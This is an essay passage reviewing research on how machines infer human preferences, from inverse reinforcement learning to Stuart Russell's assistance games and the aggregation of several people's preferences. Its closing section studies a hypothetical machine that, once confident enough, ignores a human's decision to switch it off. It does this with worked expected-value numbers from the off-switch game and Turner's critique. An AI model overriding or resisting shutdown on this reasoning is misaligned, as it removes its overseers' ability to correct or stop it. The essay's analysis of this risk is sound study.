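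A naive walker doesn't foresee this, because she assumes she will weigh things later as she does now. A sophisticated walker predicts she would give in, so she takes a longer route. If the detour is eight steps long, the café is still worth 10/9, or about 1.1, which is more than the nearest doughnut.

To infer preferences, the machine considers many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and in whether they are naive, sophisticated or free of this kind of discounting. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which of them probably took the observed route. When the walker ends up at the doughnut shop, the machine infers that she either chooses very randomly or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not so much more that she could have resisted the doughnut.

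False beliefs make it harder to infer preferences from actions. Suppose a walker takes the long way to the café, and the noodle shop on that route is closed. She may have been avoiding the doughnut shop on the short route, or she may have wanted noodles and wrongly believed the shop was open. The machine gives each explanation a probability.

In one test, the walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a model that did not allow for temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% said she preferred the café. In another experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation of her route. In a third experiment, people were not told what she knew or liked, and they wrote their own explanations.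 They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked the same three explanations highest.

The agreement is encouraging, but the 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The 54% is also a share of people, while the 59% is one model's confidence, so their closeness means little. The walker was a figure on a map, with no real preferences to check. Evans and colleagues could compare the model only with human opinion, and they listed finding another standard as a priority.

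### A planner and a reward

Their machine could recognise temptation because its designers had listed temptation as a hypothesis. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that without further assumptions, a machine cannot work out both what a person wants and how she goes wrong from her behaviour alone.

Mindermann and Armstrong describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The machine has access only to the resulting policy. To make its task as easy as possible, they assume that it is given the full policy, which specifies exactly what the person would do in every state. It then has to split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

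Many pairs produce the same policy. For the naive walker, they include these:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
|---|---|
| Plans for the café but gives in to nearby temptation | The café more than a doughnut |
| Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else |
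| Ignores her wishes and follows a fixed script | Nothing |
| Acts as the tempted walker would if all her values were reversed | The exact opposite of the first row's values |

Every row predicts that she enters the doughnut shop, and the rows also agree in every other state. The last row matches the others because its two reversals cancel, just as multiplying a number by −1 twice leaves it unchanged.

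For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy, so the behaviour can't rule out any reward function. Watching a rational person in a second environment can narrow down her reward function, but this doesn't work for a person who makes mistakes, because her planner could ignore the reward in every environment.

Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about agents that cannot trust their reward signal. Whatever policy such an agent follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss. The same is true of a machine that can't rule out any reward function.

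### Why simpler explanations don't help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that this preference does not rule out a planner that ignores the reward, even though such a planner sounds contrived.

They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. A program that contains the simplest planner and reward that fit the walker's behaviour can produce her whole policy with one more instruction, which runs the planner on the reward. A few more lines can turn that policy into the reward "1 point for whatever she does", and a few more can add a planner that picks the highest reward. The pair in the table's second row is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation, whatever that is. The same holds for the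 script-follower and the planner that picks the lowest reward.

The explanation in the last row needs even less extra code. If the intended explanation takes a million lines, its mirror image takes those lines plus two minus signs. A machine therefore can't use program length to decide whether to help the walker reach the café or keep her away from it.

Mindermann and Armstrong proved these results assuming that the programming language is reasonable. Otherwise, somebody could rig a language so that the single character "0" stood for the intended pair, which would make that pair the simplest. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable, but they require only that it can express operations like "negate this" and "pick the largest" in short programs.

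They also conjecture something stronger, that the intended pair is much more complex than the bad ones, so a preference for simplicity would actively favour the bad ones. They argue that a full description of someone's irrationality has to include the strength of every bias and how it varies. In anchoring experiments, for instance, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one description requires information that isn't in the behaviour. And philosophers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one that others accept.

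These reasons are plausible but don't prove the conjecture. The last is weak, since people have failed for centuries to find many things that later turned out to exist. But the practical problem doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the mirror image alone shows that the machine needs some other basis for choosing.

Mindermann and Armstrong call that basis a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observation can supply such a belief. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about how things are cannot by themselves show how things ought to be. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what a friend wants and when she is being foolish.

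### Learning the mistakes from data

A modest assumption might be enough if a neural network learns the planner from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) studied how little a builder has to assume in that case.

Choosing a bias by hand is risky because the machine can misread mistakes caused by a different bias. In the paper's example, a graduate student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline because he underestimated how long it would take. A machine designed to account only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and then delete his draft so that he can write it again.

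Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out the mirror image, in which she wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible, so they added one of two further assumptions. The first is that what she wants is already known for some of the tasks. The machine learns how she plans from those tasks and uses the result to infer what she wants in the rest. The second is that she is close to rational. The machine then starts with a network trained to imitate a rational planner and adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit her behaviour.

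The tests of both methods used 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares, and behaviour from twelve kinds of simulated demonstrator. Some demonstrators were naive or sophisticated about temptation, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. Half also chose actions with some randomness. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect if it followed the inferred reward function.

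| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes a perfectly rational person | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| Learned planner, with known wishes in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting close to rational | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, with no such start | 2.6% |
| Exact planning formula instead of a network | 71.9% |

The 2.6% figure illustrates the impossibility result. Without the assumption that people are roughly rational, the machine learned almost nothing from 8,000 demonstrations about what anyone wanted.

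Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the learned planners because neural networks plan imprecisely. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, the exact formula scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the method with some known wishes. They concluded that the loss from imprecise planning is much larger than the gain from learning someone's biases. Their averages favour learning more than this conclusion suggests. The exact formula scored above 96% with most of the noise-free demonstrators, including biased ones, but only 8.7% with two of the noisy ones. It was the better choice only when its assumption about noise was roughly right, which nobody would know in advance with a real person.

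All the demonstrators were programs, so the scores are little evidence of how well either assumption fits people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that assuming someone plans the same way across tasks is a strong assumption, since people may have different habits of thought for different kinds of problem.

### Inferring values from other values

Even a machine with a perfect account of someone's mistakes would see only a small part of what she cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had to show it. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. He can infer this because the cousin probably wants to stay healthy and unhurt.

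His proposal is that machines should make such inferences too. People value many things as means to others, so a machine that knows someone's basic values and beliefs can calculate the rest. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome x is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if it doesn't. Suppose a woman named Miriam rates catching flu at −100 and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, it is worth −5 − (−20) = 15 to her. The inference also runs the other way. A machine that sees her get the injection can infer that she wants to be vaccinated, and then that she wants to avoid flu.

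De Font-Reaulx argues that IRL tends to miss this structure. It might attach a reward to being vaccinated without representing the reason, and would then keep recommending a vaccine that had stopped working. An IRL system can, in principle, attach the reward to avoiding flu instead. But both rewards may fit Miriam's past behaviour, just as rewards for turning left and for reaching the hospital both fit the ambulance driver's.

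De Font-Reaulx's argument extends what a machine can learn from a few well-understood values. It also offers some reassurance about disasters that nobody has lived through, since almost everything people want depends on avoiding them. It doesn't solve the problem of the planner, because the calculation assumes that Miriam's values follow from her beliefs in a roughly rational way, which is a normative assumption. He reports no experiment, and he leaves open what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe it is harmless.

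### How wrong the model may be

Any assumption a builder adds will be somewhat wrong, because no formula fully describes how a person chooses. These errors would matter less if small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, worked out when this holds.

Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are with a distance between 0 and 1, which is 0 exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order. Subtracting one function from the other would not work, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers enormously without changing which policies are better. Two functions with tiny rewards can also be numerically close even though opposite policies are optimal under them.

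Suppose the machine assumes that people choose according to model f, but they really choose according to model g. Skalse and Abate call f "ε-robust" to g if the reward the machine infers is always within a distance ε of the true one. The definition also requires the inferred reward to be within ε when people do follow f, and f to be able to account for any behaviour that g might produce.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, and gives an exact test for when a wrong model of the person is harmless. The person must behave exactly as the assumed model would with some reward function equivalent to the person's own. An error in β passes this test because it only rescales the inferred rewards, which still rank everything correctly.

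Other small errors can do serious damage. The 2024 analysis covers wrong values for a model's parameters, including the discount factor. The payments added by the reward shaping described earlier cancel along a route only if the person and the machine use the same discount factor. If the person's factor is 0.99 and the machine assumes 0.98, then 1% of the payment for entering each state fails to cancel. With payments of 1,000, that leaves 10 points at every step, which could outweigh everything the person cares about. The machine can't tell from her behaviour whether her true reward includes such payments, so it can't correct for them.

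Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. This is a worst-case result, because their definition requires a guarantee for every reward function the machine considers. A builder who knows that the reward depends only on travel time and tolls could exclude reward functions that give 1,000 for entering a street, which would reduce the risk of large errors, but nobody has such a short list of what human values in general depend on.

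### Short records and hidden information

Accurate predictions of a person's behaviour are weak evidence that a model has her values right. Suppose a pianist practises scales for 99 days and gives a concert on the hundredth. A model in which she loves scales will be right on 99 of the 100 days. A model in which she is preparing for the concert could be right every day, but only if it also captures how practice leads to a performance. If its timetable is off by two days, it will predict less accurately than the model that is wrong about what she wants. If the record stops before the concert, it contains no evidence favouring the correct model.

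Most available records are short. Websites observe many users briefly, which makes it hard to tell whether two people have different goals or are at different stages of the same plan. A company that follows one user for years still sees only what she does online. It may have a record of a student reading her course notes every evening but not of the exam she was preparing for.

Procrastination shows that a long record can also mislead. If a task is worth doing and nothing is gained by waiting, a rational person does it on the first day. A machine that expects rational behaviour with some noise will therefore treat each day of delay as evidence that she doesn't care about the task, even though people put off things that matter a great deal to them. If its model includes hyperbolic discounting, the machine can attribute the delay to that instead.

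The machine never observes what a person knew, and it may even be unclear what she did. A driver who swerves by reflex has turned the wheel, but whether that expresses a preference depends on what happened in her head. Any software that sorts movements into actions has an assumption about this built in.

### People who are still learning what they like

Most of this work treats a person's way of choosing as fixed. But someone new to films may watch comedies, documentaries and horror before finding out that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are poor evidence of her taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while she is still learning them herself, when the observer sees what she chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

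They first assume only that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn her favourite by always guessing that it is the option she picked last. When rewards run from 0 to 1, the total loss from following these guesses exceeds her own by at most 1.

But the observer may never learn how she feels about anything else. Suppose she watches thrillers from the first day and never tries another genre. She might love thrillers and hate the rest, or she might like everything equally. She has no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem for no-regret learners in general, however long the observation lasts. An assistant that knew only her favourite genre would be little help on an evening when no thrillers were available.

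An observer can learn more from a noisier learner. If her choices follow the Boltzmann model and her estimates of what she likes become accurate over time, the observer can count how often she picks each genre and take logarithms to compare their values. With 70% thrillers, 10% documentaries and β = 1, thrillers are worth ln 7, or about 1.9, more than documentaries. Her early experiments distort the counts, but their share of the record falls over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove limits on the total error, which imply that the average error shrinks if she learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option reasonably often.

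The work is mathematical, with no human participants, and it requires the observer to know β. A perfect Boltzmann chooser must also estimate the value of every option accurately, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that people with limited minds can't do this.

Systematic mistakes can also reveal a person's preferences, if the machine has a correct model of them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice shows nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

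### People whose foresight varies

People also look further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, built this into the method Fu and colleagues used to teach their simulated ant to crawl. Their program trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a rough estimate of the reward after that. Another network learns which mixture of these policies best matches people's choices in each situation.

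Kim and colleagues used records from two simulated road tasks. In one, 52 people tried to cross a busy road within 30 seconds, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. On episodes kept out of the training data, the new method's top prediction matched the person's action 64.7% of the time in the crossing task and 71.8% on the highway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for the standard method. A version that kept the mixture fixed within each episode reached 61.7% and 67.5%, so letting foresight vary from moment to moment accounts for about a third of the improvement in the crossing task and about half on the highway.

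Simple imitation, which uses no reward function, predicted actions even better, at 68.9% and 79.4%. So the new method can only be justified by what it shows about people, and the results there are mixed. Its inferred rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, not much lower than the correlations between repeated runs of the new method. A better model of foresight improved the predictions but seems to have changed the inferred preferences little.

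Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred foresight with questionnaires. More anxious people varied their foresight less in the crossing task (a correlation of −0.30), but the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for their scores in the task. More impulsive people shifted further towards long foresight near other cars on the highway (0.42 after the same control). In the crossing task, they seemed to shift further towards short foresight, but not significantly. The highway finding is uncertain because people's measured shifts agreed only weakly (0.17 to 0.28) when Kim and colleagues retrained the model from a different random start.

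## Observing everyone, as Stuart Russell proposes

The methods described so far learn from one person at a time. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who had raised the problem of inverse reinforcement learning two decades earlier, proposed that machines should learn from everybody. He gave three principles:

1. A machine should have no aim except to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
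2. It should start out unsure what those preferences are.
3. What it learns about them should come, in the end, from human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" very broadly. He imagines a person watching two films, each showing in detail a life she might lead, and saying which life she would rather have. Anything that could affect her answer counts. He wants machines to have a separate model of each person's preferences, eventually perhaps billions of them, rather than one ideal set of values for everyone.

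"Behaviour" is broad too, covering books, broadcasts and even Sumerian records of copper traded for barley, as well as what people do in front of a camera or a keyboard. The way people have arranged the world is also evidence of what they want. A visitor to an empty house could guess from a vase in the middle of the table that the owners don't want it to fall. Much of the written record is propaganda or fiction, so Russell wants machines to treat what people say as moves in a game rather than as statements of fact.

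### Serving people without copying them

Russell argues that a machine can learn from everyone, including people who lie, steal and cheat, without learning to do those things itself, just as criminologists study criminals without becoming criminals. His example is an official who takes bribes for building permits because his salary won't cover his children's education. A machine that copied his behaviour would take bribes too, but Russell's machine would infer that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for ways to help that don't hurt anyone else.

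The machine's only aim is for people to get what they want, so it doesn't adopt the official's wants as its own either. A robot that watches its owner eat breakfast should learn to make breakfast, and it would be useless if it learned to want breakfast for itself.

This is a good answer to the fear that machines will copy bad behaviour, but it depends on finding a harmless want behind the harmful act. The official wants money for school fees, and there are honest ways to provide it. If a bully wants his victim to suffer, there is no harmless way to give him that. Russell concedes that machines may need to treat people who actively want others to suffer differently.

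### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned the idea into mathematics in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Two players, a human and a machine, act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. She knows θ, while the machine has only a prior probability for each possible value. Both players try to maximise the expected value of

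Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(state, human action, machine action; θ)

where the sum runs over the time steps t, and γ is the discount factor. The machine can base its actions on everything it has seen so far, but not on θ itself.

In ordinary IRL, the demonstrator acts as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, she knows that the machine will act on what it learns, so she may choose an action to teach it something. Russell gives a numerical example in the slides for his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019). Harriet values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, but the robot considers every split of a dollar between the two equally likely. She first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

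If she cared only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot would conclude that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up two cents, but the robot learns that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. An observer who assumed she was maximising the value of her own turn would misread her choice.

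Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it has a plan that is worth +10 to Harriet with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 6 on average if she allows the plan only when it is good. So the machine does better by letting her decide whether to switch it off. A machine that was certain of her wishes would gain nothing by waiting.

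All this assumes that the human has fixed preferences and knows them. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell agreed that this isn't an accurate model of the world. He said θ is closer to what philosophers call welfare, and he called the everyday notion of a preference "ultimately a fiction of some kind", though a useful one. He chose the simplest assumptions that would let researchers make progress on a related problem.

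### A test in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house in a world modelled on the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without being shown the design. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each either empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. A correct change to a block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1.

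The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and it learned to build little or nothing. Early in training it couldn't tell what the player wanted, so most of the blocks it placed were wrong, and it learned mainly to stop placing them. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the player's next actions and the rewards, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan ahead.

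These are the results on houses that neither assistant had seen in training, with a program trained to imitate human players in the human's place:

| | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. They rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human, and considerably more helpful than an assistant trained by the more conventional method of pretraining and fine-tuning. The assistant also responded to corrections. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one extra block, it removed the rest.

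This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems. But the players knew exactly which house they were meant to build, every block was either right or wrong, and the house affected no one else.

There are also limits on what any assistant can guarantee. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which a person and an assistant interact many times and her wishes can change each round. The two have to develop a shared code so that the assistant can work out what to do from each of her actions. With only ten possible wishes and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of policies. Their algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would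 have earned. Assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe, they also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

Even the 63% holds only if the person follows a prescribed algorithm, the assistant learns the reward after each round, and her sequence of wishes is fixed before the game starts. The last condition rules out an assistant whose behaviour changes what she wants.

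### Why not serve only the owner?

With a single human in the game, the machine never has to weigh one person against another. A builder could try to preserve this by having each robot serve only its owner. Russell imagines a robot called Robbie, whose owner, Harriet, has scheduled a meeting with the secretary-general on her wedding anniversary. Robbie resolves the conflict by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

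Robbie will take other people into account if Harriet cares about them, but otherwise he may delay planes and empty strangers' bank accounts for her. Russell doubts that laws would fix this. Making Harriet liable for what Robbie does would give him a reason to avoid getting caught, and a capable machine would keep finding loopholes. He could also inconvenience people without breaking the law, for example by pushing into every supermarket queue on her behalf.

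Perfect impartiality has a different problem, which is that nobody would buy a perfectly impartial robot. For example, Harriet might come home hungry and ask for dinner, only for Robbie to tell her that people in Somalia need him more and leave. Russell suggests that Robbie should be somewhat more loyal to Harriet, perhaps in relation to what she paid for him, and that society might compensate her when it needs his help. If loyalty does depend on the price, though, rich people's preferences will get more weight than poor people's.

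### Adding people up

The economist John Harsanyi argued that an agent acting for several people should add up their utilities, the numbers that measure how much each person wants each outcome. By Russell's account, Harsanyi assumed that the people and the agent all choose between gambles as consistently as utility theory requires, and that if everyone is indifferent between two options, the agent should be too. It follows that the agent must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Harsanyi also argued that an impersonal agent should give everyone the same weight.

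A small example shows why Robbie has to add up people's utilities. Suppose he can get either one theatre ticket, which gives whoever receives it a utility of 10, or two cinema tickets, one each for Alice and Bob, which give them a utility of 5 each. If he tosses a coin for the theatre ticket, Alice and Bob each have an expected utility of 5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the cinema. Robbie must then be indifferent too, and can't prefer the cinema because nobody misses out. Anyone who finds that unfair has to reject one of the premises, as many people would.

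Russell points out that Harsanyi also assumed, without saying so, that everyone has the same beliefs about how the world will turn out. Without this assumption, the weights have to change over time. Russell's slides credit this result to Critch, Russell and Desai (2018).

In Russell's example, Alice wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure of sunshine. Both are happy if Robbie promises the cinema in case of rain and the beach otherwise. Say Alice puts the chance of rain at 90% and Bob puts it at 10%, and both start with a weight of 0.5. If Robbie judges each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, the part of his total that concerns rain is

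0.5 × 0.9 × Alice's utility + 0.5 × 0.1 × Bob's utility

So if it rains, Alice's wishes count nine times as much as Bob's. Both accept this beforehand because each expects to be the one who gains. But the new weights apply to everything that happens after the rain, including dinner, and being wrong about the weather doesn't make Bob's taste in food any less real. Russell calls the formula "inegalitarian-sounding".

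Someone who grew up surrounded by propaganda would fare worse, losing influence again and again through no fault of her own. A builder could instead keep the weights fixed and use the machine's own beliefs for everyone, but then some people, judging by their own beliefs, would think they were getting a bad deal from the machine.

### Comparing one person with another

Adding people's utilities makes sense only if they are on the same scale. In Russell's example, Alice will give up one lollipop to avoid one pinprick. The lollipop might be worth 1 to her and the pinprick −1, or they might be worth 1,000 and −1,000, and she would make the same trades either way. The same ambiguity made it impossible to separate β from the size of a person's rewards, but here it affects other people. If a lollipop is worth 1,000 to Alice and 1 to Bob, Robbie should give all the lollipops to Alice.

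The economists William Stanley Jevons and Kenneth Arrow considered comparisons of utility between people impossible or meaningless. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a problem that would remain even if the comparisons could be made. He imagined a "utility monster", whose pleasures and pains are so intense that a machine adding up utilities would give it nearly everything. Russell is not sure the monster can be dismissed as imaginary, since humans are roughly utility monsters compared with rats.

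Russell is more hopeful than Jevons or Arrow about comparing the strength of different people's preferences. He suspects that people's scales differ, but not by very large factors. Researchers could compare brain activity when two people eat a lollipop, or measure both people's wishes in something everyone has, such as minutes spent waiting in an airport. These are sensible places to start, but each assumes that something is equal between people. A minute may matter much more to a nurse between shifts than to a man with the afternoon free.

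### People who know they are being observed

Once the scale determines who gets what, people have a reason to distort it. In *How to make AI that works, for us*, an article for Science Focus, Russell warns that people may pretend to be utility monsters to get a larger share.

Harriet had no such reason in the paperclip game, because she and the robot had the same reward and misleading it would only have hurt her. When the robot serves two people, its reward is the sum of theirs, and neither person has the same reward as the robot. Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists this case among the extensions of the basic game. Fickinger, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) named it the multi-principal assistance game, where a principal is a person the machine serves.

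Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot that can help only one of them each day. Its help saves Alice 4 minutes and Bob 6. On the first morning, the robot watches how long each is willing to queue, then spends the next 30 days helping whoever waited longer. If both are honest, Bob gets the robot. But if Alice queues for 7 minutes, she wins help that saves her 120 minutes over the 30 days. Together, they save 60 minutes less than if both had been honest, not counting time spent queueing. Bob may then start queueing longer too, and the robot mostly learns how determined each of them is to win.

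If the robot were offering only one day's help, Alice would be spending 7 minutes to save 4. Having to spend time or effort discourages exaggeration, but this protection weakens when a machine uses one observation to settle many later decisions, as it usually does when learning a person's preferences. Signals that take little effort, such as complaints and clicks, offer even less protection.

### Sadism, envy and pride

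So far Alice and Bob have cared only about themselves. Russell lets them care about each other by giving each a "caring factor". If W stands for a person's own well-being, then

Alice's utility = W(Alice) + c(Alice) × W(Bob)

Bob's utility = W(Bob) + c(Bob) × W(Alice)

and the sum that Robbie maximises is

(1 + c(Bob)) × W(Alice) + (1 + c(Alice)) × W(Bob)

The weight on Bob's well-being therefore depends on how Alice feels about him. Suppose Bob is kind, with a caring factor of 0.5, and Alice is selfish, with a factor of 0. Robbie has 10 units of food to divide, and each person's well-being is the logarithm of their share, so extra food matters less the more they have. Robbie gives Alice 6 units and Bob 4, because Bob cares about Alice and she doesn't care about him.

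Russell accepts this kind of result because he thinks Bob would be at peace with it and would resist taking anything from Alice. In this example Bob would do neither, because an equal split would raise his utility, including his concern for Alice, from about 2.28 to 2.41.

Negative caring factors are the more serious problem. Suppose a harm lowers its victim's wellbeing by 10, and each onlooker has a caring factor of −0.1 towards him, so the harm pleases each onlooker by 1.

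| Onlookers | Victim's loss | Onlookers' pleasure | Sum | Sum without malicious pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | +1 | −9 | −10 |
| 20 | −10 | +20 | +10 | −10 |

The sum rules out the harm when there is one onlooker, but with twenty the weight on the victim's well-being is 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1. The machine would then treat his suffering as a gain and look for more ways to cause it.

Harsanyi avoided this by leaving sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum. He held that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. Russell agrees that the designers of machines may put a cautious "thumb on the scales of justice" here. The last column of the table shows that both harms are then forbidden again, however many people would enjoy them.

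But the machine can't learn this rule by watching the onlookers. Twenty people cheering a beating and twenty people cheering a concert all seem to be getting something they like, and nothing in their behaviour shows that one kind of pleasure should count and the other shouldn't. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision is another example of what Mindermann and Armstrong call a normative assumption.

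The rule excluding malicious pleasure is also hard to apply. Football fans enjoy a rival's defeat, and the victims of a fraud may be glad to see the culprit sent to prison. Whether that is malice depends on why they are pleased. Some harms involve no malice. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* reports Russell's view that a person's right to life outweighs someone else's sincere religious belief that requires killing that person. The believers may wish the victim well, so excluding malicious pleasure wouldn't protect him. Protecting him takes a second rule, which, like the first, doesn't come from the believers' behaviour.

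Envy and pride are more common than sadism, and Russell is less sure what to do about them. The economist Jeffrey Sachs once told him about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Envy makes a person unhappy about the gap between someone else's well-being and her own, and pride makes her happy about a gap in her favour. Mathematically, both work much like sadism, because the other person's loss alone can make her happier.

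Russell's slides simply propose to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy together. The book is more careful, partly because these feelings may be essential to self-esteem and partly because it is hard to separate them from kindness. Suppose Alice has a caring factor of 0.5 towards Bob, but also loses 0.3 for every point by which his well-being exceeds hers (and gains 0.3 for every point by which it falls short). Her utility comes to

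1.3 × W(Alice) + 0.2 × W(Bob)

Alice will make the same choices as a woman with no envy and a caring factor of 0.2 / 1.3, or about 0.15. If Robbie removes the envy, Alice's factor should return to 0.5, while the other woman's should stay at 0.15. He can't tell from their choices which of them he is dealing with, so he doesn't know how much envy to remove.

### Is behaviour really the ultimate source?

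These rules raise doubts about Russell's third principle, that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. If moral rules must filter what a machine learns from behaviour, then behaviour looks like one source among several.

Russell could reply that moral judgement is also behaviour. He notes that most books and broadcasts are about people doing things and other people being upset about it. If a machine learned from everyone, its data would include the laws against beatings and the outrage that beatings cause. Suppose 1,000 people elsewhere dislike the beating by 0.05 each. The sum with twenty onlookers is then −10 + 20 − 50 = −40, so the machine would forbid the beating without a special rule.

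This helps in a society where most people object to cruelty. But the victim's safety still depends on how many people object and how strongly. With 100 objectors, the sum is +5 and the beating goes ahead. Harsanyi's exclusion protects the victim even when nobody else minds, so the machine can't derive it by adding up people's preferences.

The first principle mentions only human preferences, which raises a similar question about who belongs to "everyone". Russell replies that people care about animals, so a machine serving people will take animals into account too. He thinks it would be hard to justify building machines that give animals more weight than humans do. In the earlier formula, each person's well-being has a weight of 1 before anyone else's feelings are counted, while an animal's starts at 0 and depends entirely on how much people care about it. People who think that suffering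 matters whoever feels it will find this as arbitrary as leaving the victim at the mercy of the crowd.

Future people are even harder to account for, because some decisions affect how many of them there will be. Maximizing total wellbeing can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller, happier one. Russell thinks we lack a fundamental principle for comparing populations of different sizes, and that a machine planning far ahead would need one.

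### Would the machine keep listening?

In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019), Alex Turner doubted that Russell's scheme was robust even with only one human. Turner, who had worked for two summers at Russell's research centre, worried among other things that the machine would defer to people only until it had learned enough from them.

The off-switch example shows how this could happen. When the machine was 60% sure that its plan was good, waiting for Harriet raised the expected value from 2 to 6. If it is 99% sure, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9, so waiting adds very little. If Harriet also makes the wrong decision one time in twenty, waiting is worth only about 9.4, and the machine does better by ignoring her.

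If the machine is right 99% of the time, that may be acceptable, as Turner allows. Russell could add that people's preference for staying in charge also counts. He says a well-designed robot wouldn't carry Harriet to the top of Everest, because she wants to climb it herself. Likewise, a machine that had learned her preferences properly would take into account how much she minds being overruled. But her wish for control would then be one factor in the calculation, and a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

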